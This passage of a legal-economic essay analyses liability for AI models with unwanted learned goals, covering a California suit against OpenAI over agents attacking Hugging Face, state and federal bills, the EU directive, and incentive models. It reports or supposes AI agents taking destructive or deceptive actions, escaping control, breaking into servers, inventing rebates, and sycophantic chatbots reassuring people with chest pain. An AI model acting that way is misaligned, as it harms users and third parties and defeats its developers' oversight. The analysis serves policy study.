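California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the one most closely related to unwanted goals. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably and sometimes take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task,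 but still removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment.

This applies Lior's argument that a developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to a problem it knew about. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman accused the state of singling the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That response may help with public opinion, but it could hurt OpenAI in court, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, an industry's shared shortcomings do not excuse any of its members.

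A public nuisance claim does not require a product or a sale, so it can cover a model that never left the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. This comparison closely resembles the risk-utility test, applied to an activity instead of a design.

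The attorney general says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. The state seeks injunctions, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, but not damages on Hugging Face's behalf.

### What AB 316 takes away

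California's AB 316, a 2025 statute in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The statute does not affect other defenses, and it expressly permits evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

AB 316 does not specify which kind of claim an injured person has, or whether a model is a product. It also limits defenses based on unwanted goals less than it seems to. Suppose a medical chatbot reassures a man with chest pain. AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the model decided by itself to reassure him. But the developer may still defend the same event by arguing that no one could have foreseen that training on reviewers' scores would teach the model to reassure people with chest pain. That argument is a defense to negligence and to a design claim under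 the 1998 Restatement. In a California design claim under *Barker*, neither argument would help the developer much, because the jury judges the design in hindsight.

The statute matters more for businesses that use other companies' models. Before it passed, a clinic that installed the chatbot might have told the jury that nobody there wrote or approved the reply. Now the clinic has to show that it chose and supervised the system with care.

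An early version of another California bill, SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers protection in personal injury and property damage suits if they obtained a certificate from a private body approved by the state. Such a certificate would fit a negligence claim, where it is evidence of care, but not a manufacturing defect claim, where a maker is liable even if it was careful.

### The AI LEAD Act

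U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim that private individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could bring. Developers could not use contract terms to escape liability.

The bill would make a developer liable for a defective design, for a failure to warn, for breaking an express warranty, and for selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. It does not mention manufacturing defects by name. The last ground uses nearly the same words as section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, which Geistfeld wants courts to return to. A plaintiff complaining of an unwanted learned goal could therefore argue, as Geistfeld does, that a model that malfunctions is in a defective condition regardless of its design. A developer would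 answer that Congress chose the phrase to cover flawed individual units, and that a trait shared by every copy should be treated as a question of design.

An express warranty is a specific promise about the product. If a developer advertised that its model would always direct people with chest pain to emergency care, the man could sue for breach of that promise without proving a defect. The model specification would not support such a claim unless the developer had presented it to customers as a promise.

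### A bill with conduct in the definition

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model state law called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The act covers general-purpose models that could kill or seriously injure people, or disrupt critical infrastructure, if they operated without meaningful human control. It would classify these models as products, however they are delivered, and their developers as manufacturers. A developer would share liability with the businesses that distribute or deploy its model, to the extent that each contributed to the harm.

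The bill goes further than AB 316 on autonomy. It would bar a defendant from arguing that the model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design", and it covers harmful outputs whether or not anybody foresaw the specific output. The developer of the medical chatbot therefore could not defend itself by citing the passage of its specification that forbids reassuring replies. Because the bill limits only defenses, the man could still cite that passage to argue that the model departed from its design and so had a manufacturing defect.

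The bill leaves the category open. A court would decide whether a model is defective under the state's existing doctrines, including all three kinds of defect, and would also consider a list of factors covering control mechanisms, safety and security protocols, and testing before release. For example, it would look at whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time, and whether the developer had planned for "emergent capabilities" and tested the controls under realistic conditions.

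Several of these factors concern what the developer did, not what the model is like. Suppose that two companies train identical models. One tests its model thoroughly, finds nothing and releases it, while the other releases without testing. The models are equally dangerous, so under ordinary design law either both are defective or neither is. The bill gives a court a reason to treat only the untested model as defective. Ramakrishnan's objection that the design question leaves out testing therefore doesn't apply to the bill. But "defective" no longer describes the product alone, and a jury would find it hard to say how this claim differs from negligence.

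Other parts of the text would be stricter. Courts would apply the factors in light of the state of the art, but a developer that had kept up with it could still lose if its model fell short of the listed practices. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume they were unfavorable to the developer.

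The bill is less clear about models that a developer uses only in-house. Its definition of a deployer includes someone who runs a model for their "own use", which suggests the drafters had internal deployment in mind. But defectiveness still depends on state product liability law, which usually requires a sale or other commercial distribution. A judge would have to decide whether the bill also removes that requirement by classifying the model as a product.

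### Europe's single definition

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. It is not always clear which directive covers a model that its developer keeps changing, because a substantial modification counts as putting a new product on the market. The preamble extends this rule to software updates and continuous learning. A chatbot released in November 2026 and heavily retrained the following spring would probably come under the new directive.

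Member states must pass national laws to carry out the directive by the same date. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so if a country is late, an injured person there has to rely on its old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording permits.

The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. This settles in Europe a point that OpenAI disputes in Florida. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the university lab that published a sycophantic model for research would not be liable under it.

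The preamble also says that information is not a product, which gives chatbot developers a possible defense. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised applying grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours. The writer had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would compare its chatbot's reply about chest pain to the column. The man could answer that his claim concerns software, which the directive lists as a product, and that the software composed the advice for him from his description of his symptoms.

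### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This single test covers manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings. A court considers all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, its effect on the group of users it is meant for, and any safety rules that apply.

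For an unwanted learned goal, this means the man doesn't have to show that the specification is a blueprint or that training counts as design, the argument that took up most of the American analysis. It also doesn't help the developer that every copy has the tendency. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice went further for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which patients depend on to stay alive. If a group of these devices had an abnormal potential for failure, each one could count as defective without proof that it had the flaw. A patient whose medical model belonged to a version with a known harmful tendency could try the same reasoning.

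Without the categories, judges still have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect, and national courts have partly rebuilt the categories to do so. In a 2009 case about side airbags that went off without a crash, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the problem as one of design and considered whether a safer alternative was technically possible and reasonable. By contrast, in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions, an English judge had held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, even though nobody could yet screen for the virus.

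The chest-pain case comes out differently under these two approaches. A judge following the German approach would ask how the developer could have trained the model better, as under the 1998 Restatement. A judge following the English approach would ask whether the public had accepted that a medical chatbot may talk people out of calling a doctor, and the man would probably win.

Under the directive, a product is not defective just because a better one exists or comes along later, so the release of a new model does not by itself make its predecessor defective. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court may take into account that it failed to do so. For example, if a company sells a filter to block dangerous chatbot replies and one gets through, a court could count that against the company, although the failure is only one of the circumstances and not automatically a defect.

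### Systems that keep learning

Article 7 also directs courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble explains that people may legitimately expect a maker to design its software to prevent hazardous behavior, and that a maker whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. This language directly addresses the kind of conduct that American plaintiffs are struggling to classify.

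Most current chatbots do not learn in this way, since their weights stay fixed between updates. The medical model acquired its tendency before release, so the man needs only the basic definition. The learning rules matter for systems that adjust to their users, such as a chatbot that was safe at release but learned from a year of patients' ratings to reassure people. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at release. Under Article 11 they lose that defense if the defect comes from software, updates or a related service within their control. A developer that hosts its model keeps that control, but one that has published the weights and supplies no updates has probably given it up.

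### Presumptions of defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier by requiring courts to presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

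The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, so Gladys Escola would have had an easy case. A chatbot that urges a healthy teenager to kill himself would probably qualify too. The man's case is less clear, because a sensible doctor might tell some patients "it is probably indigestion."

The court must also presume a defect or its causal role if he shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. He might send his messages to the model a hundred times and show that it reassured him 70 times, and the developer would then have to rebut the presumption.

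The malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts has a similar trigger to the directive's but is weaker, because a developer could still win by showing that it took care. Under the directive, evidence of care alone is not enough, because the developer has to disprove the defect or the causal link.

### Risks that science could not detect

A maker is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defense comes close to excusing careful developers, but its standard is objective. In a 1997 case between the European Commission and the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice referred to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the usual practice in the industry. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its competitors also failed to run a test that researchers had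 already published.

For unwanted goals, the defense depends on what counts as discovering the defect. In the English blood case, the hospitals' supplier knew that some donations carried hepatitis but could not tell which, and the judge refused the defense because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a developer in 2026 could not use the defense for reward hacking or sycophancy, which researchers have described many times, even if no available test would have revealed the tendency in its particular model. A developer could still use it for a kind of goal that nobody had yet reported. If courts read the text more literally, as referring to the defect in the particular product, the defense would cover any goal that the best tests could not detect.

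For this defense, courts applying the 1985 directive looked at what was known when the maker put the product into circulation. The new directive also counts what becomes known while the product is still within the maker's control. If researchers published a test for the reassuring tendency in March and the man asked about his chest pain in June, the developer of a hosted chatbot would lose the defense, but one that had published the weights in January and supplied no updates would probably keep it. Member states may also exclude the defense under certain conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it under the old directive.

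### Where the American gaps remain

The single definition settles the question of category, but only natural persons can sue under the directive. They can recover only for death, injury, medically recognized harm to mental health, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The table compares some earlier examples. The American column applies only if a court accepts the model as a product.

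| What happened | American product liability | European directive |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reassured a man with chest pain | Design claim, and perhaps a manufacturing claim | Likely claim, if his messages reliably bring out the reply |
| Reversed scores in the training data led to dangerous advice | Probably a manufacturing claim | Likely claim, whatever the cause |
| A released agent broke into a company's server and destroyed data | Design claim | No claim, because the victim is a company |
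| A sales agent invented a $5,000 rebate | No claim, because the loss is only financial | No claim, for the same reason |
| A model used only in-house drove a man to attack his brother | No claim, because there was no sale | No claim, because the developer never supplied the model |

Europe is no better prepared than the United States for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Because Hugging Face is a company, it would have to sue under a particular country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

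## Which rule would make developers most careful?

European and American law would often reach the same result for an injured person, but liability rules also affect what companies do before anyone gets hurt. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it. The strength of that incentive depends on the rule and on how much the developer could pay.

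Economists who study accidents distinguish care, which is how safely someone does something, from activity, which is how much of it they do. A driver takes care by slowing down in the rain and reduces activity by staying at home. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model and closing the loopholes in its training environments, while activity is how widely the developer deploys the model.

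### Care and activity

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how the main liability rules affect both decisions. In the basic model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a firm spends *x* on care. An accident does harm *h* and happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The total expected cost to society is therefore *x* + *p(x)h*.

Under strict liability the firm pays for both its precautions and the harm from accidents, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also cheapest for society. Under negligence the firm pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the level that is cheapest for society, the firm will take exactly that much care, because taking less would leave it paying for accidents as well. In theory, then, both rules produce the same level of care.

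Strict liability and negligence produce different levels of activity, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much business to do. Suppose a coding agent costs $1.00 per task to run, and reasonable precautions add $0.10. The agent still does an average of $0.20 of damage per task to other companies, so the full cost is $1.30. In a competitive market, a strictly liable developer has to charge about $1.30, but under negligence a careful developer can charge $1.10. A customer who values the task at $1.20 will buy it at the lower price, although it costs society $1.30.

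The effect is different when the victims are the developer's own customers. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know the risk and have to bear it themselves eat out less often, so negligence does not lead to too much activity. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. Under strict liability their beliefs matter less, because the price of the meal already includes the expected cost of the illness. Users of a medical chatbot cannot know that it has learned to reassure people with chest pain, so they are like diners who underestimate the risk. Shavell adds that strict liability does not fully solve the problem for losses that money cannot compensate, such as death.

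Strict liability also gives victims less reason to limit their own exposure, because they expect full compensation. A defense based on the victim's carelessness encourages them to take care, but not to do less of the risky activity. Shavell concludes that the better rule depends on whether it matters more to limit the injurer's activity or the victim's. When an agent attacks a company's server, the developer's activity matters more, because the company can hardly leave the internet. It is less clear whose activity matters more when someone consults a chatbot about every ache instead of seeing a doctor.

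The court also needs much less information under strict liability. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane because an injured person would struggle to prove that a new one was necessary. If the firm must pay for every crane accident, it will replace the crane whenever that costs less than the accidents it would prevent, even if nobody could prove that it should. Much of the care that goes into training a model is also hard to see from outside, such as how closely engineers read strange transcripts or how long they spend choosing the weight of a new reward.

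Courts can misjudge the care they do see. If firms can predict that courts will require too little care, they will take only that much. If firms cannot predict what a court will require, they may take too much care, to be on the safe side.

A negligence court can consider some decisions about activity levels. Ramakrishnan answered Weil that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. But a jury can more easily decide that a developer should have held back an agent than that it should have served 80 million people instead of 100 million. Under strict liability, the developer makes that calculation itself. This assumes that strict liability covers every developer, since a rule that applied only to those that state safety goals would lead to Geistfeld's "perfection tax".

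### When nobody knows a safer method

Suppose an agent saves its customers $200 million a year and does $80 million of damage to other companies, and no known method would reduce the damage. The developer would probably win a negligence case, because it has not omitted any precaution and the agent does more good than harm. It would also win under the risk-utility test, even in California, because the benefits outweigh the risks. Under strict liability, it would owe $80 million a year.

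Now suppose that a $30 million research project has an even chance of finding a training method that would halve the damage and cost $10 million a year to use. If the project succeeded, a strictly liable developer would save $40 million a year in damages, or $30 million after paying for the method. Given the even chance of success, its expected gain is $15 million a year, which would cover the cost of the project in two years.

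Under negligence, the developer gains nothing from the project, because it wasn't paying for the damage. If the project succeeded, the new method would even become a precaution that a reasonable developer takes, and the developer would have to spend $10 million a year on it or risk liability.

Customers and the press may still push the developer to do the research, and a university or competitor may do it instead. A plaintiff could also argue that a reasonable developer would have looked for a better method. But the court would then have to judge what that research would have found if anyone had done it, and Shavell's point about missing information applies fully. This is the best economic argument for strict liability for unwanted learned goals, because the methods for preventing them are still unreliable.

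Ramakrishnan thinks the gap is small in practice. He looked for cases in which a developer sued over dangerously misaligned behavior had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This is useful evidence about what defendants think will persuade a jury, but it doesn't show how much a company would spend on research if the law required only existing precautions.

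### A developer that cannot pay

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call a firm that cannot do so judgment-proof, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a firm better incentives than strict liability does.

He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in harm. Without a safety regime, the risk of that harm is 2%. A basic regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. He writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk.

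The totals in this table, in millions of dollars, follow from his figures. The negligence columns assume that courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care.

| Safety regime | Total cost to society | $5 billion firm, strict liability | $5 billion firm, negligence | Firm that can pay in full, strict liability | Firm that can pay in full, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
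| Basic | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 1,050 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 400 | 205 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive regime. It costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% risk of a $200 billion loss, for an expected total of $400 million, far less than under any other regime. But the small firm can lose only its $5 billion, so a 1% risk of disaster costs it an expected $50 million instead of $2 billion. Under strict liability, the basic regime is therefore cheapest for the firm.

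If the advanced regime counts as reasonable care, a firm that adopts it owes nothing after a disaster. The advanced regime then costs the firm $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one, so the firm chooses the advanced regime. To this extent, the figures support Ramakrishnan.

They do not support him on the comprehensive regime. It would cost the small firm $200 million, even if it gave complete immunity, while the firm could choose the basic regime, accept the risk of bankruptcy and expect to pay $60 million. The threat of liability is too small to justify the extra spending under either rule.

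The result also depends heavily on what the court counts as reasonable care. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and reduces expected harm by $800 million (0.4% of $200 billion). A court that applied the Hand formula to these figures would therefore require the comprehensive regime. The small firm would find that too expensive and choose the basic one, just as it would under strict liability. In this example, negligence makes the firm safer only if the court requires less care than the formula does.

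A firm may not know what jurors will think. If jurors would certainly condemn the basic regime, the advanced regime is worth its cost only if the chance that they would condemn it too is below 40%.

The firm's wealth matters as much as the rule. If the standard is the advanced regime, negligence produces more care than strict liability only for firms with between $4 billion and $8 billion. A poorer firm would choose the basic regime or none under either rule, and a firm with more than $8 billion would choose at least the advanced regime under strict liability too. Above $37.5 billion, a firm would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability but only the advanced one under negligence.

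A firm that can pay the whole $200 billion therefore has the better incentive under strict liability, because its own costs are the same as society's. It would have an equally good incentive under negligence if the court required the comprehensive regime. But the court would have to know the costs and risks of all three regimes to choose the right one, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

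Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger when a precaution would limit the size of a disaster instead of making it less likely. In another of his examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence the safer release may persuade a jury that it was careful. If the developer were worth $500 billion and the safer release made immunity certain, it would be willing to give up as much as 1% of its worth, or $5 billion, in profit.

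He also expects negligence to give a company's lawyers more influence. A general counsel can tell the executives that good testing and safeguards may save the company from ruin after a disaster, but he writes that counsel has no such argument under strict liability. This overstates the difference a little, because the lawyer could still point out that safeguards make ruin less likely. In the example, that is enough to move the strictly liable firm from no safety regime to the basic one.

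### Punitive damages in smaller cases

To deal with firms that could not pay for a disaster, Weil would keep strict liability and add punitive damages in smaller cases. When an AI causes an accident that its developer can pay for, courts would also charge the developer for the risk that the same kind of behavior would cause a disaster it could not pay for.

This idea is economically sound. Shavell generally opposes damages above the actual harm because they make firms too cautious, but he makes an exception for injurers that sometimes escape liability. If a polluter gets caught only one time in four, the court should multiply the damages by four, so that on average the polluter pays for all the harm it does. A developer that would go bankrupt also escapes most of its liability, but because it can't pay the damages rather than because it isn't caught.

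If the $5 billion firm caused a $200 billion disaster, $195 billion would go unpaid. Suppose the tendency behind the disaster is 50 times as likely to cause a smaller accident, in which an agent does $10 million of damage. The court in the smaller case would add one-fiftieth of the unpaid amount, or $3.9 billion, in punitive damages. The firm's expected costs would rise to about $2 billion with the basic regime, $1.05 billion with the advanced one and $400 million with the comprehensive one. These are nearly the same as the costs to society, so even the small firm would choose the comprehensive regime.

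This rule is hard to apply because the court has to know how large the disaster would be and how much more common the smaller accidents are. Estimating the disaster at ten times its true size would scare developers away from useful products, while too low an estimate would leave much of the problem in place. There may also be no smaller accidents to punish, if a model behaves well until it has the chance to do enormous damage.

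American law would have to change as well. A strictly liable developer may not have been reckless enough to owe punitive damages. A legislature could relax that requirement, but not the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, and $3.9 billion is 390 times $10 million. Courts sometimes also consider the harm that could have happened, which would help Weil, but they would have to be persuaded that a $10 million accident nearly became a much larger disaster.

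### Useful services that a strict rule might suppress

The economic model so far includes only the benefits that the developer receives, but many benefits go to other people. Ramakrishnan thinks this is the most serious objection to strict liability for general-purpose models. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm but does not receive all the benefits, so it may withhold a service that does far more good than harm.

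In one of his examples, a model answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the developer earns one cent per answer, since most users pay a flat subscription or nothing, and the average answer is worth $2 to the user. Occasionally someone uses the information for self-harm, which adds an average cost of 20 cents per answer. The service is clearly worthwhile, but a strictly liable developer would lose 19 cents on every answer and would train its model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable as long as answering was reasonable.

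The same incentive could influence which markets developers enter. Ramakrishnan expects a strict rule to make chatbots for the public less attractive than equally profitable services for businesses, because some members of the public are in a mental health crisis. He also mentions vaccines, which manufacturers probably stopped making or underproduced because of liability. Congress later shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits, though it created a program to compensate injured patients.

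Economists usually reply that the government should pay for outside benefits directly. Shavell favors strict liability combined with subsidies, and Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits outsiders. Developers would then pay for all the harm they cause and receive something closer to the full value of the benefits they create.

Ramakrishnan answers that general subsidies would not work. Even with a $1 billion grant for medical AI, the developer in the example would lose 19 cents on each answer, so it would take the grant and still train the model to refuse. An effective subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular questions, and an agency would need great expertise to administer it. He doesn't expect a legislature to create such a scheme soon. Until one does, he thinks courts should avoid strict liability for activities with large outside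 benefits.

This is a good answer where the useful behavior and the harmful behavior are the same, as with medical information or a tool that finds software flaws. It is weaker for unwanted learned goals. Nobody benefits when a model talks a man with chest pain out of calling a doctor, so suppressing this tendency would not withhold anything useful. Ramakrishnan says that a carefully drawn strict rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid the objection. His remaining reason for preferring negligence there is that some firms cannot pay damages.

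But the objection still applies to the release of the model as a whole. If a developer cannot remove the unwanted tendency, it must either accept the liability or withhold the model, including its useful parts. The agent in the example, which saves customers $200 million and does $80 million of damage, could stay on the market under strict liability as long as the developer can charge those customers at least $80 million more than the agent costs to run. If most of the benefit went to people who never paid, the agent might be withdrawn.

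A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The common law already treats abnormally dangerous activities this way, and blasting is the standard example. Under the Restatement, an activity qualifies only if it is highly dangerous even with reasonable care and is not in common use.

Shavell argues that the common-use exception is a mistake and found no other country that has it. He reasons that a dangerous activity is no less dangerous when many people do it, and that the total harm is greater. For example, as more companies offer models that can attack computer networks, such models could become common enough to escape strict liability just as the overall danger grows.

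Ramakrishnan sees other difficulties with the narrower rule. American courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous goods rather than use them. The line is also hard to draw between a model that can attack a power grid, one that finds flaws in complex software and one that finds flaws in simple programs. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how much risk each model creates and how good the reasons for releasing it are, which a negligence court would consider anyway.

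### Liability for almost everything, or for much less

Outside the law reviews, some writers on AI policy want much broader liability than Ramakrishnan does. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, Wentworth (2023) argues that manufacturers should usually pay for harm from their products, even when users misuse them. Wentworth's reasons are that some users will always be careless or malicious if there are enough of them, and that only the manufacturer can design a product to withstand misuse.

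He answers the fear of lost services by arguing that "liability is not a ban". His example is a steam railroad whose sparks set fire to crops. A railroad that has to pay for the fires can keep running if it earns more than they cost, and will raise its fares to cover them. If it earns less, it should close. Similarly, AI companies that were liable for deepfakes would raise their prices somewhat, and over time they would have reason to license celebrities' faces and make their products harder to misuse.

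The railroad example assumes that passengers pay for nearly everything the railroad is worth. Ramakrishnan objects that when a service greatly benefits people who don't pay for it, the company may have to close even though it does more good than harm.

Wentworth's strongest historical evidence is workers' compensation. Employers once paid for few workplace injuries, and workers often ignored safety rules. Workers' compensation laws made employers pay for injuries according to a fixed schedule, regardless of fault, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. Employers kept hiring, but they added guards to machines and enforced safety rules, and accidents fell. Factory injuries were frequent, and the schedule limited what each one cost, so employers could plan for them. The example is therefore better evidence about liability for bad medical advice from a chatbot than about liability for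 a $200 billion disaster.

Unlike Weil, Wentworth rejects punitive damages. He thinks they work like a ban, because they are meant to force the company to change instead of letting it pay for the harm and carry on. He allows one possible exception, which Shavell also makes, for harms that are common but rarely lead to a claim. This exception would not obviously cover Weil's smaller cases, where the victim does sue and the punitive damages are meant to charge the company for the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened.

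Readers of Wentworth's post objected that malicious users can prevent their own misuse far more cheaply than a manufacturer can, and that one extreme event could bankrupt a company that does more good than harm. One asked whether his view meant that the September 11 attacks should have bankrupted Boeing. In the discussion, Wentworth suggested that the manufacturer should pay the victims first and then recover what it can from whoever caused the harm intentionally. The objection about malicious users is less of a problem for unwanted learned goals, because there may be no wrongdoer other than the developer to sue.

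Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is much more skeptical of liability as a way to govern AI. He points out that vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and online services all developed under some protection from lawsuits, and that software has mostly escaped tort liability in practice. He fears that judges could end this without a legislative vote, and that only a few lucky plaintiffs would win large sums. His examples show that innovation can thrive under a liability shield, but not that it would have failed without one.

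But he doesn't think the current situation can last, and he considers it the riskiest option for developers to defend. He suggests that developers accept a regulator or follow agreed best practices in return for protection from lawsuits. His more unusual proposal is that AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers. A contract would set each side's share of the risk and could provide for third parties. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones.

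The people most at risk may not be parties to the contract. A company whose server an agent attacks, for example, has agreed to nothing and would have to rely on two other businesses to protect it. A law could require minimum compensation for outsiders, as Ball allows, but legislators would then have to decide what outsiders may recover and when, much as they do in tort law.

Ball's criticism is most persuasive for catastrophes. He argues that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them, because the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend not to think about them. Ramakrishnan's figures suggest that the incentive could be weak even for rational managers, since a firm with $5 billion can lose no more in a $200 billion disaster than in a $5 billion one.

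For such risks Ball suggests a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power. If the law required the $5 billion developer to buy full cover, and the premium matched the expected harm, the firm would pay $2,010 million in total with the basic regime and $400 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the comprehensive regime. The victims of a disaster would also be paid. But the insurer would have to know how much each regime reduces the risk, and Ball notes that nobody yet has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk.

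## Which rule would make developers look for unwanted goals and report them?

An insurer pricing the risk of an AI disaster would depend mostly on what developers told it, because they have the models, the training records and much of the expertise. Ramakrishnan thinks getting better information about these risks may be the most urgent task in governing advanced AI, and he is disturbed that tort law may hinder it. A developer that searches for unwanted goals and records what it finds also produces evidence for people who may later sue it.

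### What a developer gains from not knowing

How much that evidence hurts depends on the claim. Suppose one developer's specification says that the model must send anyone with chest pain to emergency care, while another's says only that it should be careful with medical questions. If courts treat a specification as the intended design, the man with chest pain has a manufacturing claim against the first developer, but in a suit against the second he has almost nothing to compare the reply with. Lawyers would therefore advise developers to write vague specifications, just as Geistfeld's perfection tax gives developers a reason not to state safety goals. But Ramakrishnan notes that developers use these documents to generate training data, so a vaguer specification would probably produce a less reliable model.

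In a design case, a developer's incentive to measure a model's risks depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. Under the 1998 Restatement the plaintiff bears it and loses if nobody can measure the risks, so the developer gains by not measuring them. In California the burden falls on the developer, which loses if it has no measurements. If it measures the risks and the results are bad, it loses a case that it would have lost anyway, although it may also owe punitive damages.

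Published repairs also help plaintiffs. If a developer publishes a way to use reviewers' scores without teaching the model to reassure people, anyone injured by a later model can cite the method as a reasonable alternative design. The developer loses little if it already uses the method, but its competitors now have to adopt it or explain why they didn't. A company that found the same repair but thought it too expensive to use would have a strong reason not to publish it.

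In negligence, a bad test result shows that the developer knew about the danger, and a missing test may show that it should have known. When the test is standard, like the general questions that expose emergent misalignment, testing and not testing carry roughly equal legal risk. But the tests most likely to find an unreported goal are those that nobody outside the company has thought of. No plaintiff is likely to complain that such a test is missing, so the developer runs a legal risk only by carrying it out.

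### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem, even though a strictly liable developer pays whether or not it tested, so its test records can't make it liable. One of his two reasons is that knowledge still affects the size of the award. Evidence that a company ignored a danger can bring punitive damages and tends to increase what juries give for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of damages, but he thinks that would do too much harm, since ordinary compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

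His other reason is that plaintiffs must prove causation under any rule. Evidence that a model can cause a certain kind of harm costs a strictly liable company more, because the company has no defense left once a victim proves the connection. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model it was, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can log its use. Both rules therefore give developers an incentive to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, however, publishing them without a good reason may itself be careless, and he sees nothing in strict liability that similarly offsets the incentive.

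A numerical example shows when each rule encourages testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new medical model has learned to reassure people who need a doctor, which would do $100 million of harm. Victims could trace only 40% of that harm to the model. A $1 million test would catch the tendency 60% of the time. If the test finds the tendency, the developer can repair the model for $5 million or, if no repair exists, withhold it and lose $40 million in profit. Releasing it anyway would cost at least as much as withholding it, since the test result would help victims prove their cases. The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming that juries always blame a developer for skipping the test and never blame one that ran the test and acted on the result.

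| Who bears the cost | Skip the test | Test, with a repair available | Test, with no repair available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under strict liability | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Developer under negligence | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Society as a whole | 10.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

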